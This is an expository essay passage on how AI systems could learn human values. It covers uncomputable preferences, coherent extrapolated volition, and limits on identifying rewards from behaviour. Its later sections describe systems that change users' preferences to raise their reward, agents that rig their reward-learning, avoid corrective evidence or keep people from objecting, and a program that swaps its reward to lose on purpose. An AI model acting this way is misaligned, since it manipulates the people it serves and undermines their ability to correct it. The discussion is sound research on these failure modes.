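This changes if her answers can take infinitely many forms. Suppose that whenever Marta allows a job, she also states how many steps it takes to finish. The robot can check each "allowed" by running the job for that many steps. If a job she labels "forbidden" does finish, the robot will eventually see it finish. So a program can refute the theory with certainty, even though no program can compute what the theory predicts. Like the timings in Papazov and Flammarion's work, the number of steps replaces an open-ended wait with a check that is sure to end.

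Kelly and Schulte construct a much more extreme theory with this property. Its predictions are not definable in arithmetic, so no finite number of nested limits would compute them, yet a program can refute it with certainty. The program may need later observations to detect that an earlier one contradicted the theory, however long it computes in the meantime.

An ideal Bayesian learner, which assigns probabilities to theories and updates them on the evidence, cannot make such a delay, because it must give a theory probability zero as soon as the evidence contradicts it. Kelly and Schulte prove that no Bayesian learner definable in arithmetic can test their theory successfully on every stream of observations, although an ordinary program can. The Bayesian learner itself assigns total probability zero to the streams on which it fails. Kelly and Schulte built the theory for this purpose, and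 leave open whether any hypothesis of scientific interest has the same property.

A test like this would let the robot discover that it had misunderstood Marta's rule. But the test needs her answer, and the robot has to decide what to do about a new job before it has that answer, so the test couldn't guide the decision.

### Only finitely many questions

If the household computer only ever runs finitely many jobs, say 10,000, then Marta's rule for those jobs is computable, because a program can look up each verdict in a table.

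This is true, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible tables, and the robot doesn't know which one is correct. It wouldn't need the whole table. If it knew that exactly 6,214 of the jobs finish, it could run them all side by side until 6,214 had finished, and forbid the rest. That number has only four digits, but there is no general method for computing it from the jobs' code.

Each of the 10,000 answers becomes final at some stage, and by the latest of these stages they are all final. But no computable function gives, for every *N*, a stage by which the first *N* answers are final, because such a function would be a modulus of convergence. A manufacturer that found a week to be long enough for 10,000 jobs would have no general formula for how long to wait with 20,000.

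A related objection is that real computers have a fixed amount of memory. A job on such a machine must either finish or return to an earlier state and then repeat forever, so a larger computer could in principle determine whether any such job finishes. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, and the robot could not wait for a repetition that might take that many steps.

The objection does succeed if someone who knows the right answers labels every job on a fixed list. The robot then has a correct table, even if no program can compute Marta's rule for all possible jobs. But the robot has not inferred her rule, and it can't use the table to judge a job that isn't on the list.

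## Whether human values have a fixed and computable endpoint

The examples so far have assumed particular values for Marta, such as a list of three acts or a rule about endless jobs. With a real person, the framework applies only if the learner has something to converge on. Marta's answers today may rest on mistakes, she may never settle on better ones, and the robot may change her mind while it is learning about her. The results about uncomputable rules also assume that no program can compute where her views will settle.

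### Values beyond present choices

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, and Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A learner that predicted Fred's requests perfectly would give him box A, which is empty.

Philosophers have given similar accounts of what is good for a person. Dale Dorsey discusses subjectivist theories on which a person's good depends on what she would desire with full information or full experience, rather than what she desires now. In ideal-adviser theories, this better-informed self advises the actual one. Other philosophers appeal to reflective equilibrium, which a person reaches by adjusting her general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

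Yudkowsky extended the idea to humanity as a whole. Our coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we hope to be, and had matured together. It includes only the extrapolated wishes that converge and agree. He proposed CEV as the initial goal for a very powerful AI system.

Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying a goal through a process that would find it. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) gave what he believed was the first precise goal of this kind that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. The goal is defined by a program that simulates a person who deliberates for a very long time in a virtual environment and then writes down a utility function. Christiano's *Indirect decision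 theory* defines the utility of a world more simply, as how good he would judge it to be after idealised reflection.

On all these proposals, what Marta really values is roughly her considered view, the answer on which she would settle after enough reflection of some specified kind. If *g(x, n)* is her answer to question *x* after *n* years, that view is

*f(x) = lim g(x, n) as n → ∞.*

Marta's current choices are evidence about *g(x, 0)*, her answer today. A robot could learn all her current answers, never change its guess again, and still be wrong about *f*. To learn *f*, it would have to watch her reflect or predict how she would reflect.

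The idealisation is harder than Fred's case suggests, because Fred wants a diamond throughout and is wrong only about where it is. Suppose instead that Marta wants the robot to be honest with her mother and also to spare her mother distress, and her mother asks it about a bad diagnosis. Marta could know every medical fact and exactly how her mother would react, and still have to decide whether honesty or sparing her mother distress matters more.

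How Marta decides depends on details of the procedure that the proposals rarely specify. In seeking reflective equilibrium, for example, she might give more weight to simple principles or to her reactions to particular cases. A physicist can choose between such habits of reasoning by checking which lead to accurate predictions. Marta has no similar check if an answer is right only because she would give it after reflecting.

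Marta could choose the procedure herself, but she may be undecided about that too, or may prefer a procedure that shields her from unwelcome facts. If an idealised Marta chooses instead, we first need to know how to idealise her. Yudkowsky wants the process to be consistent under reflection, so that it counts only the desires a person would want it to count. But many procedures could pass such a test, including a cult's indoctrination, which might leave Marta grateful for having been converted that way.

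A moral realist, who thinks that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them, can answer that a good procedure is one that finds these things. The robot then has a target even if people reach different conclusions on reflection. However, it could follow Marta's reflection to its end and still miss the target, because she might not find it.

Even if these objections are right, many questions about what people value could still have fixed answers. Yudkowsky points out that Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of paperclips or solar systems, would still not want anyone to fill the solar system with paperclips. Almost any sensible way of idealising Fred's values would give the same answer. There may be a fact about what people value on questions like this one, but no fact about how they would weigh honesty against kindness in a hard case.

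### Whether reflection settles

The formula for *f* assumes that Marta's answer to each question eventually stops changing, but it may not. She might conclude that honesty matters more, change her mind ten years later when she notices how cruel this makes her, and change it back when she notices how many lies she is telling. If she alternates forever, *g(x, n)* has no limit, and she has no considered view for the robot to learn. Her rule is then not one of Putnam's trial-and-error predicates, which need a final answer to every question.

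Her answers may also settle on something that depends on the path she took. Suppose she reads two memoirs, one by a woman who told her dying mother everything and one by a woman who told her nothing. Whichever she reads first moves her, and she reads the second looking for the author's mistakes. She ends up with the same information and a firm opinion in either order, but the opinion depends on which book she read first. There is then a function *fₚ* for each path *p* instead of one function *f*.

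Designers could pick one path, but they would need a reason to prefer it. They could instead keep only the answers on which the paths agree. If they consider 100 paths and her answers settle on all of them, the robot can learn in the limit whether every path ends in "forbidden". It says "yes" whenever all 100 current answers are "forbidden", and "no" otherwise. With infinitely many paths this method can fail, because there may be no day by which her answers have settled on all of them. Whether there are finitely or infinitely many paths, questions on which they disagree are left without an answer, and questions like the one about Marta's mother may be among them.

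In general, the robot can't find out which of Marta's answers settle, even if it can compute every answer she would ever give. Suppose she runs a program on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, and switches her answer between "yes" and "no" each time it halts. If the program halts on every input, she switches forever. If it fails to halt on some input, she never gets past that input and stops switching. Deciding whether her answer settles therefore means deciding whether the program halts on every input, which no program can do even in the limit. As with her house rules, the robot can achieve only one-sided success, here by saying "settled" on every day except those on which her answer changes.

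Yudkowsky expected that reflection would often fail to give a clear answer, and he distinguished three measures of the difficulty, which he called ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when she would not want the banana if she got it but would complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her present self, and at a long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible.

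Yudkowsky proposed that the system act cautiously on the results. Where the future depends on decisions that people have not made yet, it should leave their options open. It should also require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. For example, our distant future selves might be likely to value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not follow. He thought this might not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but probably would justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If spread and muddle are too great, the system should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

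The main advantage of this caution here is that it does not require a complete *f*. But the system can only respond to disagreement that it detects. If it simulates 1,000 years of reflection and the answers have been steady for the last 900, it will find little disagreement, even though the answers may still change in year 1,001. The argument about Marta and the program shows that no general test would reveal every such case.

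With many people, extrapolation may also increase disagreement. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a more recent statement of the proposal, limits the target to what most existing people would predictably want in common. Nearly all of them might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, for example, but on little else. A contribution to the online discussion *CEV* argues that coherence becomes harder the further we extrapolate, and suggests combining people's present wishes first and then extrapolating the result. This procedure could easily have a different endpoint.

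Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a reason for more optimism. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because designers were aiming at flight. People who are trying to find out what is good might likewise reach the same narrow target. The comparison is most convincing if moral realism is true. An aircraft designer whose machine crashes learns that the design was bad. If reflection determines what is valuable, people who reach different conclusions by reflecting have nothing comparable to correct them.

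### Whether the endpoint is computable

If Marta's reflection does settle, whether a program could compute the result depends partly on how long she is allowed to reflect. Designers could define her values as what she would say after 1,000 years, but that cut-off is open to question because she might have found a mistake in year 1,001. The same problem applies to every other cut-off. Removing the cut-off gives the limit *f*, and the limit of a computable process may be uncomputable, as Marta's rule about endless jobs is.

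Christiano's 2012 proposal keeps a cut-off. The utility function is whatever a particular program would output if it ran for long enough, so it is computable by definition. But the program would need too much computation for any real system to finish running it, so an AI system with this goal would have to reason about the output indirectly. The simulated person might also have been about to change her mind when she wrote down her answer, in which case the utility function would still be well defined but would not be the endpoint of her reflection.

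A common reply to worries about uncomputable values is that human beings are physical systems, and computers can simulate physical systems. Papazov and Flammarion make this assumption when they place the brain's processes among the computable functions. If they are right, a program can in principle compute *g(x, n)*, Marta's answer after *n* years, but it does not follow that *f* is computable.

Suppose Marta objects to endless jobs and judges each job as the robot did, saying "forbidden" until she sees it finish and "allowed" from then on. A simple program can predict exactly what she will say about any job in any year, but no program can compute her final answer for every job.

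This Marta has to live forever and keep track of jobs that use more and more memory. An actual brain, left to itself, has a limited number of states that affect its answers. If it is also deterministic, it must eventually repeat itself, like a computer with fixed memory. The endpoint would then be computable in principle, though the simulation might take extremely long.

Whether the endpoint is computable therefore depends on what the idealisation adds. If the idealised person has a fixed amount of memory and no new input, her endpoint is computable. But Yudkowsky lets "thought faster" include more computing power and more neurons, and if these can increase without limit, the argument from repetition no longer applies and the endpoint could be uncomputable. If random events affect her reflection, there may be several possible endpoints with different probabilities rather than a single one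 to compute.

An open-ended process can still have a computable endpoint. Marta could reflect forever, with ever more memory, and conclude that every job is fine. Showing that human values are uncomputable would require showing that people's final answers encode a problem as hard as the halting problem. The example does this by building the problem into Marta's rule. Less artificial cases might exist, such as a wish to support only those lines of research that would eventually succeed, but someone would need to give an argument that no program could decide them.

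Marta's answers also could not establish whether her values are computable. Any finite record of her verdicts fits a computable rule, because a program can store those verdicts in a table and answer "allowed" for every other job. The same record also fits an uncomputable rule that agrees with the table and decides every other job by whether a corresponding program halts.

Even if human values had a fixed and computable endpoint, that alone wouldn't let a robot know that it had converged on them. A finite list of forbidden acts is easily computable, yet the robot still couldn't tell when it had heard the whole list. An uncomputable endpoint would add a second obstacle, because any program for certifying answers would leave infinitely many of them unconfirmed, even with complete evidence.

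### Stable guesses about changing people

Marta's robot has guessed {3, 7, 20} since day 900. Suppose that on day 1,000 she makes peace with her mother and no longer minds the robot phoning her (act 7), so she stops mentioning it. The robot hears only about forbidden acts and never removes one from its list because of silence. Its guess therefore stays the same even though her values have changed, and is now wrong. Conversely, her values may have been fixed for decades while the robot is still hearing about them for the first time.

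Gold's definition has a single target for the whole evidence stream, but it can be extended to a target that changes, provided it eventually stops changing. Suppose Marta changes her rule only finitely many times, the possible rules form a countable class, and an informant repeatedly reports her current verdict on every act. The robot lists all pairs of a rule and a day, and guesses the first pair whose rule agrees with every verdict reported from that day on.

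This learner settles on the person's final rule for the same reason as the learner that works down a list of fixed rules. Every act comes up again after her last change, so each pair with a wrong rule eventually conflicts with a label. The pair made up of her final rule and the day of her last change never conflicts with one.

The informant must label each act repeatedly, because with only one label per act, Marta might allow phone calls on day 5, start to object on day 50, and never get another chance to say so. Her record would then look the same as that of a customer who still allowed them.

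If customers can change their minds, the robot loses any certainty it had, even with repetition. When it knew that every customer forbids exactly three acts, it could announce the answer after hearing the third. Now it can announce only what Marta forbade at the time. Knowing that she will change her rule at most twice would help only if the robot saw both changes. Similarly, a limit on the robot's own changes of mind makes it certain only when it has used them all.

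If Marta never stops changing, the robot cannot converge, but it may still do well. Suppose she changes her rule on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the robot always needs five days to catch up. From day 10 to day 999,999 it is wrong on only 25 days. This depends on her changing slowly compared with how fast the robot learns; if she changed her rule every three days, this robot would never catch up.

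### Systems that change the people they learn from

So far Marta has changed for her own reasons. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study systems that can affect what a person wants. They extend the Markov decision process by adding a cognitive state *θ*, which includes everything that influences the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change both *θ* and the rest of the world.

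In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates being shown them at −100 now, but would rate it at +100 once he has changed. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, showing him the theories loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later step, so the total is zero after two steps and 800 after ten. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have an objective of this kind.

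They also prove a more general result for cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and the system can irreversibly switch her from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward after the switch is higher than any she could get without it, every optimal policy makes the switch when the planning horizon is long enough. Short horizons don't remove the problem, since a system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait because the damage to the user's trust comes later.

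Scoring everything by Bob's initial reward function protects him only if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, in which case the system leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that retraining the system at intervals might not help, since Bob would repeat that he wants to stay as he is.

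In this situation, the system could show every sign of successful learning. Its inferred reward function has stopped changing and matches what Bob wants, and each new round of questions confirms it. The function is stable because the system has kept Bob's values from changing. A company that treated a long run without revisions as proof of convergence would be rewarding the system for preventing that change.

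Knowing the endpoint of Bob's ideal reflection would not necessarily prevent it either. Carroll and colleagues class CEV as an objective that uses one privileged reward function, and show that maximising such a function can push a person away from that function. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet. He then finds that he hates the life, but the assistant keeps him at it because it still serves his original ambition.

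They compare eight objectives and find none that works in general. One that they propose themselves permits only policies that score at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Such a policy leaves none of the person's possible selves worse off by that self's own standards, but in Bob's case the only one is to do nothing. Their analysis assumes that the system already knows all the reward functions and how they change, so better learning would not remove the difficulty.

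Good and bad influence can also have the same mathematical description. Suppose the system offers Bob piano lessons, which he hates at first and later loves, with the same numbers as before. Many people would approve of this influence, although only the names of the actions in the model have changed.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues ask when a system that learns its reward function while pursuing it can steer what it learns. Their running example is a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent, whose answer permanently settles which career is right. The reward for entering the right career is 10 if it is banker and 1 if it is doctor.

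If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function, averaged over everything the learner might observe, is the same whatever policy the learner follows.

A stronger condition is that the learning process be *uninfluenceable*, which means that facts about the environment determine the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the learner only discovers those facts. This holds if the parents are sure to agree but the child doesn't know what they agree on, because asking either parent then reveals something that was already true.

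A process can be unriggable but still influenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the right career depends on whom the child asked, so the process is influenceable.

Even this weaker kind of influence can do harm. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program can expect more reward by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

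Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid containing a mother, a father, and an object for each of two careers: money for banker and a stethoscope for doctor. Each step reduced the agent's score by 0.1. The standard agent took its reward function from the first parent it asked, and if it asked neither, it gave the two careers equal weight. They compared it with a second agent that always treated the career the mother would name as the right one. The table gives the standard agent's score under its own reward function and under the mother's answer, followed by the second agent's score.

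| What the agent knows beforehand | What the standard agent does | Own score | Score by mother's answer | Other agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
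| They agree, but not on what | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because the money counts in full only after it hears her answer. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy give up reward in this way with certainty, whichever function turned out to be right.

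In the second row, the agent avoids an unwelcome correction in a different way. It can predict that either parent would say "doctor", and it does better by its own reckoning if it never asks. Its guess about the right career never changes, so someone who monitored only its guesses would see perfect stability, even though the agent produced it by avoiding the evidence. In the first row, the guess changes once and then stays fixed. It is correct by the process's own standard because the agent chose which parent would set that standard.

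As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the target by what would have happened if the system had behaved in some default way. They compare three instructions, each telling the system to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what someone wrote an hour ago, the system can't influence the target. If it refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the system can write the reward function itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the system on, the system can still write one, but gains nothing by it.

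In Marta's case, the robot would serve the values she would have had without it, so it would gain nothing by persuading her of anything. But it would never observe those values. Her actual answers come from someone who has lived with the robot for years, so it would have to work out which of her opinions it had caused. It would also have to set aside anything worthwhile that she had learned from it. Carroll and colleagues make this last criticism of objectives based on how a person would have changed naturally, because a system with such an objective would not try to help her improve on those changes.

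Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge another drawback. A learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so people must work out a great deal rigorously in advance to make one uninfluenceable. Marta's manufacturer might reasonably prefer to let her correct the robot as they go along. But then a year without corrections could mean that the robot has understood her, or that it has found ways to keep her from objecting.

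## What observed behaviour leaves undetermined about values

When Marta named her forbidden acts one at a time, the robot had to wait for evidence, but her complete record fitted only one finite set. Behaviour can leave more undetermined, since several reward functions can fit even when the robot knows what a person would do in every possible situation. If two people have different reward functions but behave identically, any learner will be wrong about at least one of them, even in the limit. IRL then fails whether or not the learner could know that it had finished.

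### One walk and many reward functions

Suppose Marta spends each hour at home, at a café or at a lake, and that the hours go on forever, which keeps the mathematics simple. From home she can stay where she is or walk to the café. From the café she must go home or walk on to the lake, and at the lake she can stay or walk back to the café. Her reward for an hour depends only on where she spends it, and each hour counts 0.9 times as much as the hour before. The robot knows all this. It sees that she always walks from home to the café and on to the lake, and then stays there.

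| Reward function | Home | Café | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Homely | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Marta has the outdoor function, she likes each place better than the one before. If she has the homely function, she is nearly as happy at home as at the lake, and puts up with an hour in the café to reach the lake. Under both functions, the walk is strictly better than any other plan. With the homely function, for example, setting out from home is worth 89 in total, while staying there forever is worth 80.

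The zero function also fits the walk, because if nothing is worth anything, every plan is equally good and anything anyone does is optimal. A learner that looks only for a reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal could guess zero on the first day and never see evidence against it.

Partial identifiability means that even unlimited data leave several reward functions possible. Ng and Russell worked out in 2000 which reward functions fit an optimal policy when rewards depend only on the state, as Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

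### Planner and reward

Marta might also choose badly. Then the robot has to work out both what she wants and how she gets from wanting to acting. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person's way of choosing by a planner *p*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* together explain a policy *π* if

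*p(R) = π.*

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows Marta's policy *π*, so it can predict what she will do in every situation and has nothing left to learn from watching her. Even so, very different pairs of planner and reward function explain her walk.

| Planner | Reward function | Why Marta walks to the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | *R* | She likes the lake best and chooses the best plan |
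| Anti-rational | −*R* | She likes the lake least and chooses the worst plan |
| Indifferent | 0 | She wants nothing and would take this walk whatever she wanted |

A robot that accepted the anti-rational explanation would predict her movements perfectly, but it would try to keep her away from the lake for her own good. Its guess could stay the same forever, since no later walk would contradict it.

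Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. They combine this with a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how large an assistant's regret can be, where regret is the gap between the reward its policy earns and the reward the best policy would earn. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that the evidence does not exclude.

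This ambiguity is worse than the one between the outdoor and homely functions, which a change of surroundings could resolve. If someone closed the path to the lake, for example, Marta's next move would help to show which function she has. But the rational and anti-rational explanations predict the same behaviour in all surroundings, so observing her in different ones cannot show which explanation is correct.

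### Why simplicity does not choose

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. The usual formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the theory. One might hope that "Marta likes the lake and plans fairly well" is simpler by this measure than the strange alternatives.

Armstrong and Mindermann's second theorem, which they state informally, contradicts this. They start from the fact that any pair that explains a policy also yields a short program for the policy, which applies the planner to the reward function. So the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest pair that explains it. Given a program for the policy, a few more lines produce either of two degenerate pairs. One is the indifferent planner with zero reward. The other combines a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Marta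 does and 0 to everything else with a planner that always chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. Both pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. The anti-rational explanation needs only two extra minus signs to turn a planner and a reward function into their opposites.

The argument depends on the programming language, because somebody could design a language in which the true explanation can be written in one character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the code for operations such as negation and searching for a maximum is short.

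They also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Such an explanation has to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these people would include the size of the effect for each of them and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions, so an endorsed explanation contains information that the policy does not.

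The conjecture is plausible, but much of the conclusion holds without it. Even if the endorsed explanation were as simple as the degenerate ones, simplicity would still not distinguish *R* from −*R*, and confusing those two is about the worst mistake possible.

Several changes to the complexity penalty fail to solve the problem. If we penalise only complicated reward functions, the indifferent planner scores best because its reward function is zero. If we penalise only complicated planners, the planner that takes the largest immediate reward scores well. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help either. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude these particular pairs, but it could still allow a mixture in which Marta acts from habit in half of all situations and takes the largest immediate reward in the rest.

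### Assumptions about people

Yet people constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and these judgements often agree, even though the theorems apply to people too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They don't despair at the result, because a few such assumptions might be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data.

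For example, designers could assume that nobody systematically chooses what they like least, which rules out the anti-rational Marta. The assumption is surely right about nearly everyone, but the robot could not have learned it from behaviour, and no behaviour would show if it were wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house, which only four tens could beat. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confident play that he holds the four tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

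Papazov and Flammarion found that seeing the steps of a computation can make every computable rule learnable. Here, though, the steps help only if we know what they mean. We can't tell that a quantity in Alice's brain represents the chance of winning without making further assumptions about her.

### Which differences matter

Suppose the designers have settled on a planner, so that only the reward function is unknown. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling Marta's true rewards at every place would double the value of every plan and leave the best plan unchanged. It therefore makes sense to count the learner as right if it finds any reward function equivalent to the true one.

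Which functions are equivalent depends on what somebody wants to do with them. Let *f(R)* be the evidence that a person with reward function *R* produces, and *g(R)* the result that somebody wants to compute from *R*, such as her best plan. In Skalse and Abate's framework, the evidence is good enough for that purpose if, for all reward functions *R₁* and *R₂*,

*f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).*

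Three kinds of change leave the ranking of all policies in a given environment as it was. One is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Another is to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. The last is potential shaping, which gives each state *s* a number *Φ(s)* and replaces the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* by

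*R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),*

where *γ* is the discount factor. If *Φ* is 5 at the café and 0 elsewhere, Marta gains 4.5 when she sets out for the café and loses 5 when she leaves it an hour later. The later loss counts 0.9 times as much, so the two cancel. In general, shaping changes the value of every plan from the same starting point by the same amount. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

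The next table applies their results to a robot that has watched Marta in one environment and has the right model of how she chooses. "Yes" means that every reward function the robot could infer gives the right answer.

| What the robot knows | Best plan there | Ranking of all plans there | Best plan elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every best action in every state | Yes | Usually no | No |
| The exact probabilities of her choices, if she chooses noisily in the standard way | Yes | Yes | No |

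If a person always chooses her favourite option, her choices reveal only which option she ranks first. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a minimal example with one state and three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. If she always takes *a*, we learn nothing about how she would choose between *b* and *c*. This gap matters only when a robot cannot provide *a*. A person who sometimes chooses wrongly reveals more, because the frequency of her mistakes shows how much worse they are for her.

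Marta's robot faces a similar problem when the council closes the path from the café to the lake, so that she can only stay at the café or go home. Her best plan is now to sit in the café if she has the outdoor function, but never to leave the house if she has the homely one. The robot cannot tell from her earlier walks which function she has.

Skalse and Abate show that reward functions that fit the same behaviour can differ greatly after even a tiny change in the environment. Suppose a bus to the lake is late exactly half the time. One reward function ignores punctuality, while another adds 1,000 whenever the bus is late and subtracts 1,000 whenever it is on time. Both give the same expected reward for taking the bus, so Marta's behaviour cannot distinguish them. If the bus becomes late 51 per cent of the time, their expected rewards differ by 20 per ride, twice what an hour at the lake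 is worth to her. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number would make the gap as large as we like. After any change in the transition probabilities, reward functions that fit the same behaviour can be as far apart as Skalse and Abate's measure of distance allows. The same holds for a change in the discount factor whenever actions affect what happens next.

This is a worst case, and we can rule out by common sense that a person wants buses to be late. But the designers have to supply that judgement as another assumption about people.

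### How much the ambiguity costs

A yes-or-no test of equivalence treats a trivial difference and a disastrous one alike. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the damage instead. They call the set of reward functions that fit all the evidence the feasible set. Each use comes with a loss *L(r, x)*, the cost of choosing *x* if the true reward function is *r*. Most existing methods pick some reward function from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the *x* that makes the worst case as mild as possible:

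*minimise over x the largest value of L(r, x) for any r in the feasible set.*

They call the loss that remains the uninformativeness of the evidence for that use.

Suppose only the outdoor and homely functions remain possible and, with the lake closed, the robot has to reserve Marta a place for the afternoon at home or at the café. If it picks home and she has the outdoor function, she loses 5 an hour. If it picks the café and she has the homely function, she loses 8. Home is the robust choice, with an uninformativeness of 5 an hour. If a possible loss of 5 an hour is acceptable, the robot can choose home without finding out what she values. Otherwise, it needs more evidence, and watching her repeat her old walk won't provide any.

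The same method can also output a reward function, with its distance from the true one as the loss. The function with the smallest worst-case distance may then lie outside the feasible set. If only the outdoor and homely functions remain, it is the function halfway between them, which is certainly not the true one. A learner that minimises worst-case distance could therefore stabilise on a reward function that it has already ruled out.

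Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee holds only if the feasible set contains the truth. If the designers assumed the wrong planner, the outcome could be worse than the worst case they computed.

### Matching every route with the wrong weights

The 2026 paper on value systems shows this kind of ambiguity in a simulation. It assumes that people agree on what each value means but give the values different weights. The simulated drivers cross a 714-segment extract of the Shanghai road network. They care about sustainability, measured by fuel use; comfort, measured by a discomfort score that rises with speed; and efficiency, measured by travel time. Each driver always takes the route with the best weighted total.

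The weights the algorithm learned from the drivers' choices reproduced their routes exactly, apart from ties between equally good routes. But for a driver whose true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, it learned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447 on average. According to the paper, fuel use and travel time are correlated on these roads, so weight on one can substitute for weight on the other.

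The error is harmless when the system plans this driver's trips in a petrol car. But if the driver switches to an electric car that uses the least energy on slow roads, the learned weights could favour slower routes to save energy, which the driver never cared about. Testing the system on a million trips before the switch would not have revealed the error.

In the paper's other simulation, firefighters weigh professionalism against saving as many people as possible, and the algorithm recovered their weights to within about 0.002. The firefighters choose noisily, and the algorithm had the exact probabilities of their choices. Given Skalse and Abate's results, that probably helped, though the two values may also have been easier to separate.

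Comparisons can remove some of the ambiguity. The paper proves that if a route's score is a weighted sum of *p* features, exact comparisons among *p* + 1 suitably chosen routes determine the weights, so four routes are enough for three features. Exactness is a strong requirement because, for each pair, the person has to give a number between 0 and 1 that encodes precisely how much better one route is. The paper suggests that ratings on a scale could approximate these numbers, but then the proof no longer guarantees the exact weights.

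### A case in which the learner can finish

Under strong enough assumptions, a robot that watches behaviour can know that it has finished learning. The derivation below uses the definition of finite identification and Skalse and Abate's theorem that reward functions share all their optimal actions exactly when they belong to the same class.

In this example, the path is open again, Marta always takes the best action, and each place has only one best action. With two options in each of three places, there are eight possible policies, and so at most eight classes of reward functions. The robot's task is to name the right class. If Marta starts at home, the robot sees her leave for the café in the first hour, leave for the lake in the second and stay at the lake in the third. These three choices fit only one class, so they are a definite telltale. The robot can give its answer after the third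 hour and will never have to change it.

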